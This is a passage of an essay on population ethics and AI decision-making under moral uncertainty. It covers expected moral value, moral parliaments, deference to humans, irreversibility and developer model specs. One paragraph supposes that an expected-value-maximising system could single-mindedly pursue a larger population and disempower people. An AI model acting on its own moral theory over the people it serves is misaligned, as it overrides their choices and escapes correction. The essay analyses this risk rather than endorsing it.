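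The system could also do nothing, though that too affects who is born. Searching for a better option seems more promising. Suppose the system found a way to protect the land while giving the 100 existing people 72 points each and 50 new people 70 each. This would be better than Conserve under all four theories, and not worse than Deplete under any of them. Expand would still be better under the total view, but the community would have less to disagree about.

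### Whether the theorems ignore the people judging

In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) object that impossibility theorems of this kind leave out the states of mind of the people doing the ranking. When we judge a policy, we imagine how it would unfold, and they think our reaction should be part of the policy's value. Most of us dislike the thought of creating a vast population with barely acceptable lives. People who already lived in such a population might be horrified by a policy that led to a small, happy one, because the change could involve their population dying out or even genocide. Aliman and Kester conclude that the theorems do not apply to rankings that take these reactions into account.

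It matters how one population replaces another. But Arrhenius's conditions compare populations with other things equal, so we can suppose that the four populations are possible futures for one community and that nobody is killed in any of them. Even if we also hold the judge and their state of mind fixed, any complete and transitive ranking they produce will still contradict at least one of the comparisons the conditions require.

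The example of the two populations shows only that different people may rank the same outcomes differently. A system could use a different ranking for each group of judges, but it would then have to decide which group to follow. A single person can also find all four conditions compelling at once.

Aliman and Kester also propose letting people experience simulated futures in virtual reality before judging them. This might help people assess the repugnant conclusion, since their judgment depends heavily on how they picture a life at level 1. But it would not let them experience the difference between a thousand such lives and a billion.

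### Weighing theories by their probability

A system that must choose could follow the theory it finds most probable. In the table, that is the total view, so the system would recommend Expand despite being 60% sure that Conserve is better. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, reject this rule for similar reasons. They examine a rule that treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. It uses each option's expected moral value, which is the sum of the values the theories give the option, each multiplied by that theory's probability.

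To add values from different theories, we need a common scale. Greaves and Ord compare 4 people at welfare level 50 with 16 people at level 25. The first group is better by 25 on the average view, and the second is better by 200 on the total view, so if the two theories are equally probable, the second group seems better overall. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million would reverse this result without changing how that view ranks anything.

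Some pairs of theories have a natural common scale. The total view and the view that counts only existing people agree that making an existing person better off is good, so we can let a point of that person's welfare have the same value on both. If the total view has probability p and the other view has the rest, the expected values are:

- Conserve: 7,000 + 3,500p
- Deplete: 7,200 + 2,500p
- Expand: 6,000 + 10,000p

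Deplete ranks first when p is below 16% and Expand ranks first above that, so Conserve never ranks first. If Expand created 25,000 people instead of 250, each at 40, the threshold would fall from 16% to about 0.12%.

Greaves and Ord prove that, quite generally, maximising expected value under uncertainty about population ethics leads to following the total view in large populations. Adding someone with welfare 20 to a population with average welfare 70 is worth 20 points on the total view, however many people there already are. It lowers the average by about half a point if there are 100 people, and by 0.00005 if there are a million. So if we give the total view any probability above zero, it outweighs the average view once the population is large enough, whatever scales we use for the two views, provided we keep them fixed. Variable-value rules are designed to approximate the total view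 in small populations and the average view in large ones. Someone who is unsure between those two views and maximises expected value tends to do the opposite.

Realistic populations may be large enough for the total view to determine a system's recommendation even if the system thinks that view is unlikely. Greaves and Ord imagine that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that the present generation could give up 0.1% of its welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The total view favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. A system that weighted the two views by their probability would therefore recommend the sacrifice if it thought the total view was more than 1/99 as probable as the other.

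Strictly, the dominant theory is a critical-level rule whose level is a weighted average of the levels the system thinks possible. With 40% for the total view and 15% for a critical level of 30, the average is about 8, so the system would count a vast population at welfare level 5 as a huge loss. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views also set no upper limit on how bad a future can be. If miserable lives count against a future and happy lives don't count for it, a larger future with the same share of misery is worse. Which theory dominates may therefore depend on how much misery the system expects as well as on the probabilities. Greaves and Ord set aside theories that leave gaps in the ranking, so their proof does not cover critical ranges.

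Greaves and Ord think it would be reasonable to treat the result as a refutation of expected moral value, though they don't recommend it. They compare the extinction case to home insurance, which is sensible even if a fire is very unlikely, and they doubt that an honest inquirer could put the probability of the total and critical-level views below about 1%. They are less comfortable with extreme cases. If we maximize expected moral value, even a minute probability of the total view means that, for any flourishing population, some enormous population with lives barely above the effective critical level is preferable. They compare this to a mugger who promises you an absurdly large reward for your wallet, and suggest that expected value may need modifying when tiny probabilities are combined with enormous stakes.

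The result also casts doubt on Eckersley's conjecture that powerful systems with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower people, unless those people threaten a wide range of objectives. A system that maximises expected moral value turns its uncertainty about theories back into a single complete ranking. It could be 95% sure that the total view is false and still pursue a larger population as single-mindedly as if it were certain the view was true.

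### A parliament of theories

We can limit this dominance with a moral parliament, in which each theory has seats in proportion to its probability and imagined delegates vote for the options their theory favours. With the probabilities in the table, Conserve beats Expand by 60 seats to 40 and Deplete by 80 to 20. A theory does not gain seats by implying that more is at stake. If the total view had a 1% probability, it would have one seat in 100, however many people Expand created.

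Plain majority voting goes too far in the other direction. If delegates for the view that counts only existing people held 51 of 100 seats, they could accept a serious risk of extinction for a trivial benefit to those alive now, and the other 49 could not stop them. Delegates could avoid this by trading votes. Those for the total view might give way on several minor matters in return for support on extinction, but what they could obtain would depend on which other decisions happened to be on the agenda.

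Eckersley also mentions parliaments but objects that they don't escape the impossibility theorems. The populations called Small, Mixed and Equal show why. Suppose a parliament has three equal factions: the total view, the average view and Sider's rule (with k = 0.999), which gives most weight to the best-off.

| Vote | Winner | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Small against Mixed | Mixed | Total view, Sider's rule |
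| Mixed against Equal | Equal | Total view, average view |
| Equal against Small | Small | Average view, Sider's rule |

Each faction's preferences are consistent, but the parliament's collective preferences form a cycle. It would need a further rule to resolve this.

Another way to give theories equal influence is to rescale their values before adding them up. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) has a chapter on variance voting, which equalises how widely each theory's values are spread. A simpler version scores each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0. With the probabilities in the table, Conserve scores 0.62, Expand 0.46 and Deplete 0.40.

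These scores depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fourth policy that leaves the 100 existing people at zero and creates 970 people at 10. None of the four theories ranks it above any of the original policies, but adding it raises Expand's score to 0.86 and Conserve's to only 0.65. This happens because Expand now scores nearly as high as Conserve on the theories where it used to score much lower. Greaves and Ord note that rescaling over all possible options would avoid this, but that it is hard to say precisely what that would mean.

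For a community choosing among a few policies, I would put the parliament's case in terms of damage limitation.

 One wrong theory can do less harm when it holds a few seats than when its stakes can swamp every other view.

### Passing the question to people

Eckersley's system asks for supervision when it can't decide between options. A designer could go further and have it leave every choice about population to humans. People could then correct the system, and no theory of population ethics would take effect without their consent. These are good reasons for deference, particularly while designers can't be sure that a system has learned what they meant to teach it.

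But the people the system asks are all alive now, and these 100 people may choose Deplete because it is best for them. If they disagree, with 60 wanting Conserve and 40 wanting Deplete, the system needs a rule for combining their answers, and the result will also depend on whose preferences count.

Eckersley warns that supervisors can approve a chain of decisions without noticing where it leads. In the mere addition paradox, a community might approve all 38 steps and end up with 52 million people at welfare level 1, an outcome it would have rejected at the start. The system could reduce this danger by showing people the likely end of the chain before they approve the first step. Its choice of comparisons would still influence them, and Eckersley notes that people often question automated advice too little.

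A more ambitious form of deference would have the system learn how people think moral questions should be settled, and then follow that procedure. People who disagree about Expand might agree to hold a public inquiry and then vote. This seems better than asking for an immediate verdict, because people can argue first, and the procedure can include trustees who can veto policies that neglect later people. But existing people would still design the procedure, and they could leave the trustees out.

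### Keeping options open

If we expect to understand population ethics better in future, we have a reason to avoid choices that nobody can undo. Extinction is the clearest example. People who survive can still decide later to have fewer children or none. So even someone who suspects that humanity should die out has some reason to wait, unless they expect terrible suffering in the meantime. This argument gives no reason to wait to someone who is already certain that humanity should die out.

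The same reasoning counts against Deplete, because the land will be gone by the time the next generation decides. It is less helpful for choosing between Conserve and Expand. The community could follow Conserve now and Expand a generation later, but then the 250 people Expand would create now would never exist. On the total view, the delay makes the outcome 5,500 points worse. If only existing people count, choosing Conserve over Deplete makes the outcome 200 points worse.

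Births are irreversible too. If some of the 50 people born under Conserve turned out to be miserable, a later change of policy could not undo their suffering. Greaves and Ord point out more generally that inaction is also an action, so we can't suspend judgement until someone finds the right theory.

Waiting is useful only if people learn something from it. Those who grow up under Conserve may prefer it because it shaped them. And if every generation postpones the decision for the same reason, the community will keep Conserve permanently without ever deciding that it is best. A designer could set a date for reconsidering the policy and say in advance what arguments or evidence would justify changing it.

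### What AI developers have written

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values listed in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains this as understanding the intentions and values of users, developers and OpenAI, all of whom exist now.

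OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. A model that followed this guidance could explain how Conserve and Expand would affect later people, but should not impose the one its own theory favoured. The Spec also tells models to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down.

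An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". "All of humanity" could mean everyone alive today or everyone who will ever live. In the three-policy example, the first reading favours Deplete.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, which *Claude's Constitution* calls the final authority on the company's vision for them. A passage quoted in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) asks that Claude's helpfulness come from care for "users' overall flourishing", and users are people who already exist. Microsoft's code of conduct, published in September 2026, tells a model to let a user turn it off.

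The two companies differ on whether AI systems might count. Anthropic's constitution describes the company as "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status, while Microsoft's code rejects the idea of AI welfare. This difference could matter a great deal for population ethics, because if a model had welfare, running a million copies of it might be a larger Different Number Choice than any human policy could be. On Microsoft's position, running the copies would add nobody whose welfare counts.

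None of these passages gives a rule for comparing populations of different sizes, and a written rule would not guarantee that a model followed it. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, told an audience at Harvard that Claude does not follow its constitution 100% of the time.
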